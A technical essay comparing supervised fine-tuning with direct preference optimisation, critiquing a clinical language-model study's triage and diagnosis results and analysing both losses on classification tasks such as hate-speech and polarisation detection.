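Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for a given label. Precision ($P$) is the share of items given the label that were labelled correctly, and recall ($R$) is the share of items that should have the label that received it. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are high. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the p-values come from McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of the two models got right. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if neither model were better. Because they made several comparisons, the researchers counted a difference as significant only if the p-value was below 0.01.

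| Task and measure | Model | Original | SFT | SFT then DPO | Gap | P value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection diagnosis, F1 | Llama | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | -0.03 | 0.55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 | >0.99 |
| Exam questions, accuracy | Llama | 7% | 28% | 36% | +8 points | 0.003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | +7 points | 0.004 |
| Summaries, score out of 5 | Llama | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | +0.13 | <0.001 |
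| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | +0.10 | <0.001 |
| Triage, physician or medical assistant, F1 | Llama | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | +0.16 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | +0.14 | <0.001 |
| Triage, urgent or not, F1 | Llama | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | +0.12 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | -0.02 | >0.99 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory values, F1 | Llama | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.09 | 0.79 |
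| | Mistral | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

One entry is uncertain because the article gives Mistral's score after SFT for choosing between physician and assistant as 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since it fits both the error rates in the preprint and the 0.14 gain from DPO that Savage and colleagues report in the abstract of the accepted manuscript. With 0.58, the gain would be only 0.08.

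DPO brought a significant gain in every comparison on exam questions, summaries and triage except urgency triage with Mistral, seven of eight in all. It brought no significant gain in either of the two comparisons on infection diagnosis. These results are the basis for the claim that SFT is enough for simple classification with well-defined criteria, while DPO improves more complex tasks.

The laboratory task is hard to reconcile with the first half of that claim. Its criterion is numerical and the researchers generated the cases to fit it, yet SFT taught neither model anything useful. Both SFT models scored close to what a model would get by giving every case the same diagnosis, which is about 0.17 if F1 is averaged over the three diagnoses. The preprint therefore limited its conclusion to text-based classification. The article's conclusion drops both the task and the qualification about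 text, which leaves infection diagnosis as the only task on the SFT side.

### The proposed explanation

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens "word-association" reasoning. They argue that because SFT shows a model only desired answers, the model learns to recognise telling words and basic concepts without deeper comprehension. DPO shows the model a good and a bad answer together, and they argue that this contrast lets it recognise more complex patterns. Word association would be enough for the infection task, since a passage that mentions white cells in the urine together with burning or urinary urgency is usually a positive case. It may not be enough for identifying urgent patient messages, which need not contain any particular word.

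They present this explanation as a hypothesis ("we postulate" in the article, "we hypothesize" in the preprint) and did not test it. They could have tested it directly with passages that mention symptoms only to deny them. A model relying on word association should mislabel these after SFT, and DPO should correct the errors if it teaches more than word association. They could also have varied the rejected answers. If the contrast between answers matters, the model should learn more from wrong diagnoses that are plausible for the patient than from absurd ones.

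The explanation also fits the two-label tasks poorly. When only two answers are possible, SFT has to lower the probability of the wrong label to raise that of the right one, so it contrasts the two labels, as DPO does. The laboratory task gives the explanation mixed support. Its cases differ only in their numbers, so SFT had no words to associate with a diagnosis, and it failed, as the explanation predicts. But DPO should then have learned the numerical pattern, and it did not do so reliably.

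### No room for a gain in infection diagnosis

SFT left so few errors on the infection task that the study could not have detected an improvement from DPO. The test set had 200 passages, about half of them positive, so an F1 of 0.98 corresponds to about four errors for Llama and 0.97 to about six for Mistral. If DPO had corrected all four of Llama's errors and introduced no new ones, McNemar's test would have given a P value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. A perfect score for Mistral would have given 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. Both values are above the significance threshold of 0.01.

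The result shows that SFT was sufficient in practice, since a hospital with a classifier this good has little reason to pay for another training stage. But it doesn't show that this was because the criterion was clear. DPO would also have shown no gain on an abstract task where SFT reached 0.98, and it might have improved on SFT in a harder task with an equally strict rule. To separate the effect of clarity from that of ease, the study would have needed a rule-based task on which SFT reached perhaps 0.75. The laboratory task might have worked, but neither method performed well enough on it.

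The researchers released their models for every task except triage, along with logs of training runs, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the account name tsavage68. It is unclear which runs produced the article's scores, so the logs are better evidence of how training tended to go than of how any one result came about. The log *UTI_L3_100steps_1e5rate_01beta_CSFTDPO* covers a DPO run on the infection task that started from an SFT version of Llama. After 50 steps, or 200 training pairs, the model had moved in favour of the chosen answer in 99% of the held-out pairs.

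The same run shows likelihood displacement. The log records rewards, which are the log-ratio multiplied by beta (0.1 in this run). The average reward of the chosen answers was 0.78 at step 50 and -1.25 at step 100, so their log-ratio fell from about +8 to about -12.5. By the end, the chosen answers were far less probable than under the SFT model. The rejected answers had fallen much further, to a log-ratio of -148, and the model still separated 99% of pairs correctly. Displacement might explain why Llama's score fell from 0.98 to 0.95 after DPO, but that difference amounts to about six passages and could easily be chance.

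### SFT barely worked on triage

The largest gaps in the study come from triage. Savage and colleagues report each model's sensitivity and specificity in the preprint's supplementary tables, and these figures affect how to interpret the gaps. For urgency, sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the model marks as urgent, and specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it marks as non-urgent. After DPO, Llama had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 90%.

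Given these figures, the F1 score of 0.91 for urgency cannot refer to the urgent messages. Even if every message that Llama marked as urgent had been urgent, a recall of 0.63 would limit F1 to 2 × 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.77. The score fits the non-urgent label if about 81% of the test messages were non-urgent, and the other five urgency scores imply nearly the same share. By the same reasoning, the scores for choosing who should reply refer to messages for medical assistants, which made up about 31% of the test set.

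We can calculate each model's accuracy from these shares. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that assigns the more common label to every message.

| Triage label | Model | Original | SFT | SFT then DPO | Most common label every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or medical assistant | Llama | 51% | 54% | 81% | 69% |
| | Mistral | 43% | 47% | 72% | 69% |
| Urgent or not | Llama | 74% | 70% | 85% | 81% |
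| | Mistral | 81% | 79% | 78% | 81% |

After SFT, every model was less accurate than the rule that ignores the message. This is surprising, because 1,300 examples with two possible labels should at least have taught the models which label is more common. Yet Llama after SFT assigned only about 24% of messages to a physician, when the correct share was about 69%. Unless the mix of labels was very different in the training and test messages, Llama had not learned even how common each label was, let alone an abstract criterion.

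This suggests that much of the gap came from a weak SFT stage. DPO may have succeeded because it changed the models more, in which case further or stronger SFT might have achieved the same. A continued-SFT control would have settled this. The researchers did search over learning rates and train until the validation error levelled off, which is more care than many comparisons take. But their highest learning rate, 10⁻⁵, is half the usual rate for SFT and twenty times the usual rate for DPO, so the range suited DPO better.

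DPO also moved the two models in opposite directions on urgency. Llama's sensitivity to urgent messages fell from 76% to 63%, while its specificity rose from 69% to 90%. Mistral's sensitivity rose from 64% to 76%, while its specificity fell from 83% to 78%. Llama therefore labelled fewer messages urgent after DPO, and Mistral labelled more. Because most messages were not urgent, this change helped Llama's score. If DPO had taught both models to judge urgency as the physician did, one would expect both to improve on both measures.

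A clinic might well rank the models differently, because an F1 score for non-urgent messages gives little weight to missed urgent ones, which could harm a patient. Llama's F1 score rose from 0.79 after SFT to 0.91 after DPO, but of roughly 38 urgent messages in the test set, it missed about 9 after SFT and about 14 after DPO. The original Llama model missed only about 4, though it raised many more false alarms than the DPO version.

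Thomas Savage, the physician who labelled the triage messages, also helped grade the models' responses and analysed the data, according to the article's list of contributions. Because only one person labelled the messages, there is no human score to compare the models with. Using one person's labels does not favour DPO over SFT, since both had to match the same labels.

### Exam questions have an answer key

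The exam results are stronger evidence for DPO. Llama's score rose from 28% to 36% on 410 questions, which is about 33 more correct answers, and Mistral gained about 29. The article doesn't mention whether the graders knew which model had produced each answer, but this probably matters less than it would for summaries because they had an answer key.

It is less clear that these gains support the proposed pattern. In the preprint, Savage and colleagues named triage and summaries as examples of tasks with abstract criteria. In the published version they added clinical reasoning, even though they tested it with an exam that had an answer key. If clinical reasoning is on the list only because the exam is difficult, the study provides little evidence that the gains depend on the type of criteria.

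The gain may also have come from extra medical information in the rejected answers. Exam writers design wrong options to seem plausible to someone who half knows the subject, and SFT did not use them. The DPO data therefore also showed that a particular tempting diagnosis or treatment was wrong for a particular patient. This explanation fits the researchers' idea that contrast helps, but it does not require DPO to produce deeper comprehension.

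On the exam task too, SFT seems to have left the model with much still to learn. In the log for *MedQA_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_03beta_CSFTDPO* on Hugging Face, the average reward on held-out questions is 2.89 for the chosen answers and 0.03 for the rejected ones, with beta at 0.3. Dividing by beta gives log-ratios of 9.6 and 0.1. The chosen answers had therefore become, on a geometric average, about 15,000 times as probable as under the SFT model, while the probability of the rejected answers had hardly changed.

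In this run, DPO mostly made good answers more probable, which is what SFT is supposed to do. The SFT model it started from had been trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the usual rate. Some of the increase may reflect the wording around an answer rather than its medical content, but a large increase on questions outside the training set is hard to explain if the model had already learned all it could from imitation during SFT. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers still had an effect, because the rejected answers did not become more probable along with the chosen ones, and the model shifted in favour of the chosen answer in 83% of pairs.

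### GPT-4 wrote and graded the summaries

GPT-4 both wrote the example summaries used in training and graded the results, so its scores may partly measure how closely a summary resembles what GPT-4 would have written. This could inflate the gains from both SFT and DPO, since both train the model towards GPT-4's summaries. DPO's gains may be inflated more, because it also moves the model away from the style of Llama 2, a much weaker model.

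The choice of rejected summaries makes each pair a rather coarse training signal. Every pair contrasts a GPT-4 summary with a Llama 2 summary, so a model can reduce the DPO loss by learning any feature that distinguishes the two models' writing, such as length or a habitual opening phrase. Those features may include better selection of clinical facts, but the pairs don't isolate it. Two summaries from the same model, one of which omitted a changed medication, would train more directly for what a physician needs.

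The gains were also small, at 0.13 and 0.10 on a five-point scale. The paired test compares two summaries of the same note, so with 300 test notes even a small improvement can be highly statistically significant if it is consistent. No physician graded the summaries, so it is unknown whether physicians would notice the difference.

The released log for one summary run shows a technical fault. In Hugging Face's *Summary_L3_1000steps_1e6rate_01beta_CSFTDPO*, the validation loss settles at 0.5961 by step 150 and stays there, and the model scores the chosen summary above the rejected one in only 14% of pairs. A pair whose two log-ratios are equal has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If 86% of the pairs stay at that value and the other 14% have a loss near zero, the average is 0.596, which matches the recorded loss. The simplest explanation is that the chosen and rejected texts in most pairs were identical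 when they reached the model, which left DPO nothing to learn from them. This could have happened if the software cut off long notes before the summary began. The run used about 1,000 training pairs, while the article describes 4,500, so it may have been an early attempt whose fault the researchers later fixed.

### Cost, model size and synthetic data

According to the article's abstract, DPO takes two to three times as much compute as SFT, but the main text gives a range of two to four times. In its two examples, 1,000 steps on the infection task took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO, while the summary task took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. The second ratio is 3.2, so the wider range is more accurate. The range compares a DPO run with an SFT run of the same number of steps, and a hospital following the full recipe would need to run both.

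One of the two limitations Savage and colleagues name is that they tested no model above ten billion parameters, though they expect the trend to hold for larger ones. In the preprint, they attribute this to the computing power required. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and a 70-billion-parameter model would have needed at least 16 processors. The gap could shrink in larger models if they reach the ceiling on more tasks with SFT alone, or grow if they make better use of the contrast between answers.

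The study's other limitation is its reliance on synthetic data, including the hospital notes and the infection passages. Only the triage messages came from real patients, and the researchers could not release them or the models trained on them for privacy reasons. Other researchers can therefore rerun the infection, exam and summary experiments with a continued-SFT control, but not the triage experiment, where the control is most needed.

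## Classification tasks, where the two methods nearly coincide

The largest gaps between SFT and DPO in Savage and colleagues' study came from triage, where the model chose between two labels. This is surprising, because the two methods have little room to differ when only two answers are possible. Rewriting both losses in terms of a single number shows how close they are.

### The two losses in terms of log-odds

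Suppose that a model puts all its probability on two labels, with probability $p$ on the right one and $1-p$ on the wrong one. The log-odds of the right label are

$$z = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds of 0 mean that the labels are equally probable, +2.2 means that the right label has a probability of 0.9, and -2.2 means that it has a probability of 0.1. Solving for $p$ gives $p = \sigma(z)$, so the SFT loss is

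$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p = -\log \sigma(z)$$

For DPO, the right label is the chosen answer and the wrong label is the rejected one. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the right label's probability under the reference model and $z_{\text{ref}}$ its log-odds, the difference between the two log-ratios is

$$\big[\log p - \log p_{\text{ref}}\big] - \big[\log (1-p) - \log (1-p_{\text{ref}})\big] = z - z_{\text{ref}}$$

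and the DPO loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The DPO and SFT losses are both versions of the logistic loss, the standard loss for a classifier with two classes, and both fall only when $z$ rises. They are identical if beta is 1 and the reference model assigns the labels equal probability. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that, for any pair of answers, the DPO loss is that of a classifier whose target is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. The SFT loss has the same form when there are two labels.

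With only two possible labels, SFT also lowers the probability of the wrong label, and the rejected label adds no information because the right label determines it. DPO's use of wrong answers therefore cannot by itself explain a gain over SFT on these tasks. Likelihood displacement cannot occur either, because there is no third answer to gain the lost probability.

### Easy and hard examples

The losses still differ in how hard they push on each example. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as $z$ rises:

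$$\text{SFT: } \sigma(-z) = 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The table compares an example the reference model gets right with one it gets wrong. Both methods start from the reference model, and beta is 0.1.

| | Right label starts at 0.9 ($z_{\text{ref}} = +2.2$) | Right label starts at 0.1 ($z_{\text{ref}} = -2.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT push at the start | 0.1 | 0.9 |
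| DPO push at the start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds at which the SFT push has fallen to a fifth | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds at which the DPO push has fallen to a fifth | 24.2 | 19.8 |

The gradients' relative sizes matter more than their absolute sizes, because common training algorithms rescale their steps. SFT's gradient is nine times as large on the example the model gets wrong as on the easier one, whereas DPO's gradients on the two start out equal. DPO's gradient falls to a fifth of its starting size only when the log-odds of the correct label have risen by about 22. For the easier example, the wrong label would then have a probability of about one in 30 billion.

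SFT therefore largely stops changing the model once it has fitted an example, while the developer has to limit DPO through the learning rate and the number of steps. If training goes on too long, DPO keeps changing the model's weights to make correct answers more certain. Because all examples share those weights, the changes can make other answers worse.

DPO's measure of success, pair accuracy, can also mislead. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a response can have the better ratio to the reference model without having the higher probability. If the right label's log-odds rise from -2.2 to -1.2, DPO's training log records the pair as correct, yet the model still gives the wrong label a probability of 0.77. The high pair accuracies in Savage and colleagues' logs are therefore not classification accuracies.

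The methods also treat disagreement between labels differently. If 70% of the labels on a certain kind of post are "yes", SFT moves the model towards a probability of 0.7 for "yes". The DPO loss is lowest when the log-odds of "yes" have risen by $\log(0.7/0.3)/\beta$, which is about 8.5 when $\beta = 0.1$. Starting from a probability of 0.5, that raises "yes" to 0.9998. Both models would output "yes", so their accuracy would be the same, but only the SFT model's probability would reflect the disagreement.

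In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each method on identical data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, SFT and DPO reached nearly the same accuracy, 89.33% and 89.17%. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence, was 0.013 for SFT and 0.105 for DPO. If the DPO model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 99.7%.

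However, the original model already had a calibration error of 0.149, so DPO mostly failed to remove existing overconfidence. DPO did make confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one was 0.82 in the original model, 0.84 after SFT and 0.76 after DPO.

### Shifts of the decision threshold

A classifier normally outputs "yes" when the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5. If training adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" for every input, this has the same effect as lowering that threshold. The model finds more of the true cases and raises more false alarms, without getting better at distinguishing true cases from false ones.

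Once SFT has converged, it exerts no overall push of this kind, because the model's average probability of "yes" matches the share of "yes" labels in the training data. At the start of DPO, by contrast, each pair with "yes" as the chosen label pushes the log-odds of "yes" up by $\beta/2$, and each pair with "no" as the chosen label pushes them down by the same amount, so the net push is towards the more common chosen label. If 60% of the pairs favour "no", DPO begins by making "no" more frequent, even in a model that already outputs it at the right rate.

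Such a shift can raise or lower an F1 score a lot. A gain in F1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more about the criterion from DPO, unless the study also adjusts the SFT model's threshold. In the triage results of Savage and colleagues, DPO made one model output "urgent" less often and the other more often, so it may have shifted the models' thresholds without teaching them more about the criterion.

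### Three or more labels

The methods differ more when there are more than two labels. Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.4 and the two wrong labels have 0.35 and 0.25. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each label, and SFT pushes the three scores by +0.6, -0.35 and -0.25. If the rejected answer in a DPO pair is the likelier wrong label, DPO starts by pushing the scores by +0.05, -0.05 and 0. Because DPO doesn't directly push the scores of answers outside the pair, its loss can reach zero in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* while one of those answers holds most of the probability.

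When there are only a few labels, developers can largely avoid this by making a separate pair for every wrong label, or by rejecting whichever wrong label the model currently assigns the highest probability. Neither is feasible when there are countless possible answers, as in summarisation.

Xie and colleagues' results fit this analysis. DPO trailed SFT by 0.2 percentage points on BoolQ, which has two labels, and by 0.9 points on sorting news articles into four categories. On two multiple-choice tests, with five and four options, it trailed by 1.7 and 2.0 points. The four tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of labels may not explain the larger gaps.

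### Paraphrase detection with GPT-2

The two-label analysis applies almost exactly to the paraphrase experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. The researchers gave GPT-2 (124 million parameters) an output layer that scores only two labels and trained the model on 283,011 question pairs from Quora. The study's printed formula for the DPO loss has no reference model, so the loss reduces to $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$, which is the SFT loss with a gentler slope.

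Adding DPO to SFT raised accuracy by only 0.18 points, to 90.05%, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. The researchers ran each setting once and chose the best epoch (pass through the data) on the same development set, so they treat the differences as descriptive. In a preliminary run from the same SFT model, with the same learning rate and beta, DPO reached 89.75%, slightly below SFT. Varying beta from 0.1 to 0.5 changed accuracy by 0.06 points.

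SFT peaked at the ninth of its ten epochs, so the tenth brought no gain. That extra epoch serves as a short continued-SFT control, although the DPO stage ran for six more epochs. The gap was wider where SFT had done less well. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, accuracy rose from 87.70% after SFT to 88.48% after DPO.

### Labels on which annotators disagree

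Paraphrase detection is a fairly clear task. If DPO is better at learning abstract criteria, its advantage should be larger where people struggle to agree on the labels. Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025) tested this on Indian social media posts in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*. Their models sorted the posts into derogatory speech, exclusionary speech (which sets a group apart, often through humour) and dangerous speech (which could lead to violence). Annotators often disagree about these categories.

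Mahajan and Rangaswamy trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on 3,156 posts and then with DPO on 790 others. For each DPO post, the rejected answer was the wrong label to which the SFT model gave the highest probability. On 987 test posts, macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three categories, fell from 69.5 after SFT to 68.4 after DPO. The score for exclusionary speech, the hardest category, fell from 52.4 to 50.2, while the score for derogatory speech hardly changed.

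A fall of 1.1 points in one run on this many posts could be chance. But DPO used 790 extra labelled posts and still did not improve the score. Fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters all scored between 65.6 and 69.5, and combining them raised the score to at most 70.4 because they made similar mistakes. This suggests that the posts or their labels impose a limit that a different loss function would not remove.

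Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) make a larger comparison in *RA-DPO*, on detecting sexism. They used two collections of social media posts: EXIST, in English and Spanish with six annotators per post, and EDOS, in English with three. For EXIST, the majority label was the chosen answer and the opposite label was the rejected one. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and two open models with 3 billion parameters, running SFT and DPO separately from the same starting model in each case. They also recalculated each model's macro F1 at the decision threshold that worked best for it. This slightly inflates every model's score, because they chose the threshold using the test posts.

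| Posts and model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | Untrained, best threshold | SFT, best threshold | DPO, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST, GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.820 | 0.821 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| EXIST, Llama | 0.522 | 0.369 | 0.596 | 0.606 | 0.593 | 0.602 |
| EXIST, Qwen | 0.524 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 0.595 | 0.600 | 0.593 |
| EDOS, Llama | 0.626 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.645 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
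| EDOS, Qwen | 0.666 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.713 |

At the ordinary threshold, DPO beats SFT by 23 points on EXIST with Llama and by 17 on EDOS with Qwen. With suitable thresholds, both leads shrink to 0.9 points, and no other comparison in the table differs by more. Wang and colleagues trace the two SFT failures to an interaction between the models' chat format and the one-word answers. SFT had learned to rank the posts about as well as DPO had, but the ordinary threshold was wrong for its scores. The two large leads are therefore not evidence that DPO is far better at learning a subjective criterion.

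Moving the threshold can even replace training. Choosing it on separate validation posts raised the untrained Llama model's score on EXIST to 0.604, above DPO's 0.596 at the ordinary threshold. With GPT-4o, however, SFT and DPO both clearly exceeded any score the untrained model could reach at any threshold. Training therefore taught that model something that moving the threshold could not, and it did so about equally with either loss.

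Wang and colleagues also split the EXIST test posts by agreement among the annotators. Where at least five of the six agreed, nearly all the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o were right on 91–94% of posts. On the 266 more contested posts, GPT-4o without fine-tuning was right on 61% and these fine-tuned versions on 63–67%, so neither method helped much where the criterion was hardest to apply.

SFT's one clear advantage was that its confidence better indicated which posts the model had classified correctly. When Wang and colleagues kept only the half of the posts on which GPT-4o was most confident, its accuracy was 95.1% after SFT and 87.6% after DPO, though the two were about equally accurate on the full set. A platform that sends uncertain posts to human moderators would therefore do better with the SFT model's confidence. DPO must have done more than scale all the log-odds by a common factor,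 since that would have left the posts in the same order of confidence.

When annotators disagree, a single label may be the wrong training target. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the distribution of their votes is a much better target than any one vote. SFT can use this distribution directly by weighting each label by its share of the votes. Wang and colleagues tried this on EXIST with the two small models. It scored 0.560 with Llama, compared with DPO's 0.596, and 0.583 with Qwen, compared with DPO's 0.566. Weighting each example by the annotators' agreement scored 0.578 with Llama and 0.585 with Qwen. These simple changes to SFT removed most of DPO's apparent lead with Llama without any preference pairs.

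### Polarisation detection

The clearest gain for DPO on a subjective label comes from Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*. SemEval is an annual competition on language tasks, and Task 9 was to judge whether a social media post was polarised. Their model, Qwen 2.5 7B, filled in a short form before giving the label. The form covered the target, the type of claim, six signs of polarisation such as vilification and dehumanisation, and a justification.

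After SFT, the model missed about half of the polarised posts. To build preference pairs, the researchers sampled several completed forms for each post and paired correctly labelled forms with incorrectly labelled ones. On the 160 development posts, DPO raised macro F1 from 0.738 to 0.789. Recall for polarised posts rose from 0.51 to 0.78, while precision fell from 0.83 to 0.71. The table gives the development results as numbers of posts and adds a later experiment on the 1,452 test posts, in which the researchers used the full training set.

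| Posts | Model | Polarised posts missed | False alarms | All errors | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 development | SFT | 29 | 6 | 35 | 0.738 |
| | SFT then DPO | 13 | 19 | 32 | 0.789 |
| 1,452 test | SFT | 158 | 137 | 295 | 0.780 |
| | SFT then DPO, 330 pairs | 132 | 155 | 287 | 0.789 |
| | SFT then DPO, 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 338 | 0.764 |

On the development posts, DPO found 16 more polarised posts than SFT but raised 13 more false alarms, so it made only three fewer errors. The SFT model had marked 36 posts as polarised when 59 were, and the DPO model marked 65. A lower threshold for the SFT model might have had much the same effect. On the test posts, where SFT already had a better balance between missed posts and false alarms, the gap shrank to about 0.9 points. More than doubling the number of pairs pushed the model further towards marking posts as polarised, and its score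 fell below that of SFT. The researchers attribute this to noise in the additional pairs, but the counts could also mean that the threshold had moved too far.

Gupta and colleagues intended DPO to reduce missed posts, and ranked correct forms first, false alarms second and misses last. But false alarms occur only on unpolarised posts and misses only on polarised ones, so no post yields a pair that compares the two kinds of error. Their ranking of errors therefore cannot have caused the shift. The selection of posts and forms for the pairs is a more likely cause.

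A later experiment with the larger model Mistral Nemo supports this. It used 299 pairs, of which 62% corrected false alarms and 38% corrected misses. On the threshold account, DPO should then make the model output "polarised" less often. In all nine runs, each with a different beta, recall fell from the SFT model's 0.827 to between 0.799 and 0.816, and precision rose. Recall also fell in four runs with older pairs that mostly corrected false alarms, although the size of the fall did not follow the exact share of such pairs.

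The remaining benefit was small in the Mistral experiment. The best run scored 0.816, compared with 0.810 for SFT, but the nine runs averaged 0.811 and three of them scored below SFT. Gupta and colleagues selected the best run by its test score, which exaggerates its lead. They also found that running DPO for too long hurt performance. With 260 of the older pairs, macro F1 was 0.801 after two epochs and 0.651 after ten.

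Their comparison of output formats complicates the case for DPO. An SFT model that output only the label scored 0.781 on the test posts. One trained to write the form scored 0.771, and adding DPO raised this to 0.789. Just over half of DPO's gain therefore made up for what the model had lost by learning to write the form. DPO lowered the label-only model's score to 0.699, but this was not a fair test of DPO on bare labels, because the pairs contained completed forms, which that model had never learned to write.

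### Labels with explanations

*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) reports a gain that is harder to explain as a threshold shift. Its models read a post, write an explanation and then classify the post. One task, HateXplain, uses the labels hateful, offensive and normal. The researchers first ran SFT on a small number of posts with explanations. They then prompted the model to write an explanation for the correct label and for every incorrect one, and ran DPO with the former as the chosen answer and the latter as rejected answers. These pairs required no new posts or human labels.

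With 256 posts per label, DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's macro F1 on HateXplain from 0.58 to 0.64. It also helped in most of the other settings tested, including a second model and two other tasks on covert hate speech. With three labels and a long explanation before each one, a rejected answer can contain a plausible but mistaken argument for a particular wrong label, which the right label does not imply. This makes the task closer to free text than to two-label classification.

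How the model receives the wrong explanations also seems to matter. The researchers tried the same kind of material with KTO, which trains on individual answers marked as good or bad. It had little effect on HateXplain and lowered scores on the other two tasks. This suggests that direct contrast between right and wrong explanations helps, although KTO may simply have been harder to tune.

Nghiem and colleagues ran no continued-SFT control, so additional SFT on the model's own correct explanations might have produced part of the gain. On HateXplain, label-only SFT on the full training set scored 0.72, compared with 0.64 for DPO with 6% of the posts. But on another task, which separates explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless posts, DPO with 7% of the posts scored 0.69, compared with 0.62 for label-only SFT on the full set. The models with explanations had also had earlier SFT on a general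 collection of explained hate-speech examples, so that lead cannot be attributed to DPO alone.

### What further controls would have to show

In these studies, the form of the answer predicts DPO's advantage better than the abstractness of the criterion does. The advantage did not consistently grow as labels became harder to define. DPO brought almost no gain on paraphrases, where the criterion is fairly clear, but it also brought none on extreme speech, or on sexism once the thresholds were right. The gains on polarisation and hate speech came from models that wrote out their reasoning before the label.

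The large triage gaps remain an exception, since those models had only two labels to choose from. Two controls would help explain both these gaps and the polarisation result.

One check is to choose the best threshold for the SFT and DPO models on validation data and then compare both on the test set. If the SFT model catches up, DPO had only moved the dividing line between the labels. If the DPO model still finds more true cases at the same rate of false alarms, that would show that DPO had taught it more about the criterion. For a model that writes its reasoning first, this check requires sampling several answers and averaging the probability of the label. Gupta and colleagues tried a related remedy, giving polarised posts 1.5 times the weight during SFT, and it did not help. But that weight corresponds to lowering the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.4, and it applied to the whole form, of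 which the label is a tiny part.

The other control is continued SFT from the same model, on the same posts, with the same balance of labels and a learning rate chosen for SFT. If its score matches DPO's after threshold tuning, the gain came from extra training. On bare two-label tasks, the rejected label adds no information that SFT lacks, so if DPO still leads, the most likely reason is that it gives easy and hard examples similar weight. Running SFT with the same even weighting would test this.

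## What a rejected answer teaches when many answers are possible

When there are only two labels, the rejected one adds no information, because the correct label already implies it. But summaries, refusals and comments on a student's essay can be good or bad in many ways, and one good example doesn't show which other answers are bad. On such tasks, a rejected answer can carry information that SFT lacks. However, DPO can also move probability to answers that nobody has judged.

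### Four possible answers

Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt. A and B are good, C and D are bad, and the training data contain only A as an example. The model computes a score $s_i$ for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities, which start at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. SFT on A pushes each score by

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial s_i} = \mathbb{1}[i = A] - p_i$$

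where $\mathbb{1}[i=A]$ is 1 for A and 0 for the other answers. The pushes are +0.8 for A, -0.3 for B, -0.3 for C and -0.2 for D. SFT pushes B down as hard as C, because the push depends on how probable an answer is and not on how good it is.

For a DPO pair with A chosen and C rejected, the $p_i$ terms cancel:

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial s_i} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i=A] - \mathbb{1}[i=C]\big)$$

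With beta at 0.1, the pushes start at +0.05 for A, -0.05 for C and zero for B and D. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that DPO does not directly update an answer that appears in no pair. The table shows the effect of one step of each method, with the DPO step scaled so that A's score rises by 0.8 in both cases.

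| | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) | D (bad) | Good answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After SFT on A | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| After DPO on A over C | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

SFT in effect treats every answer except the example as wrong. If only one of four possible answers is acceptable, this is correct, and one SFT example teaches as much as three preference pairs. If many answers are acceptable, SFT treats most of the good ones as wrong too. The difference depends on how many answers are acceptable, not on whether anyone can write a rule for recognising them.

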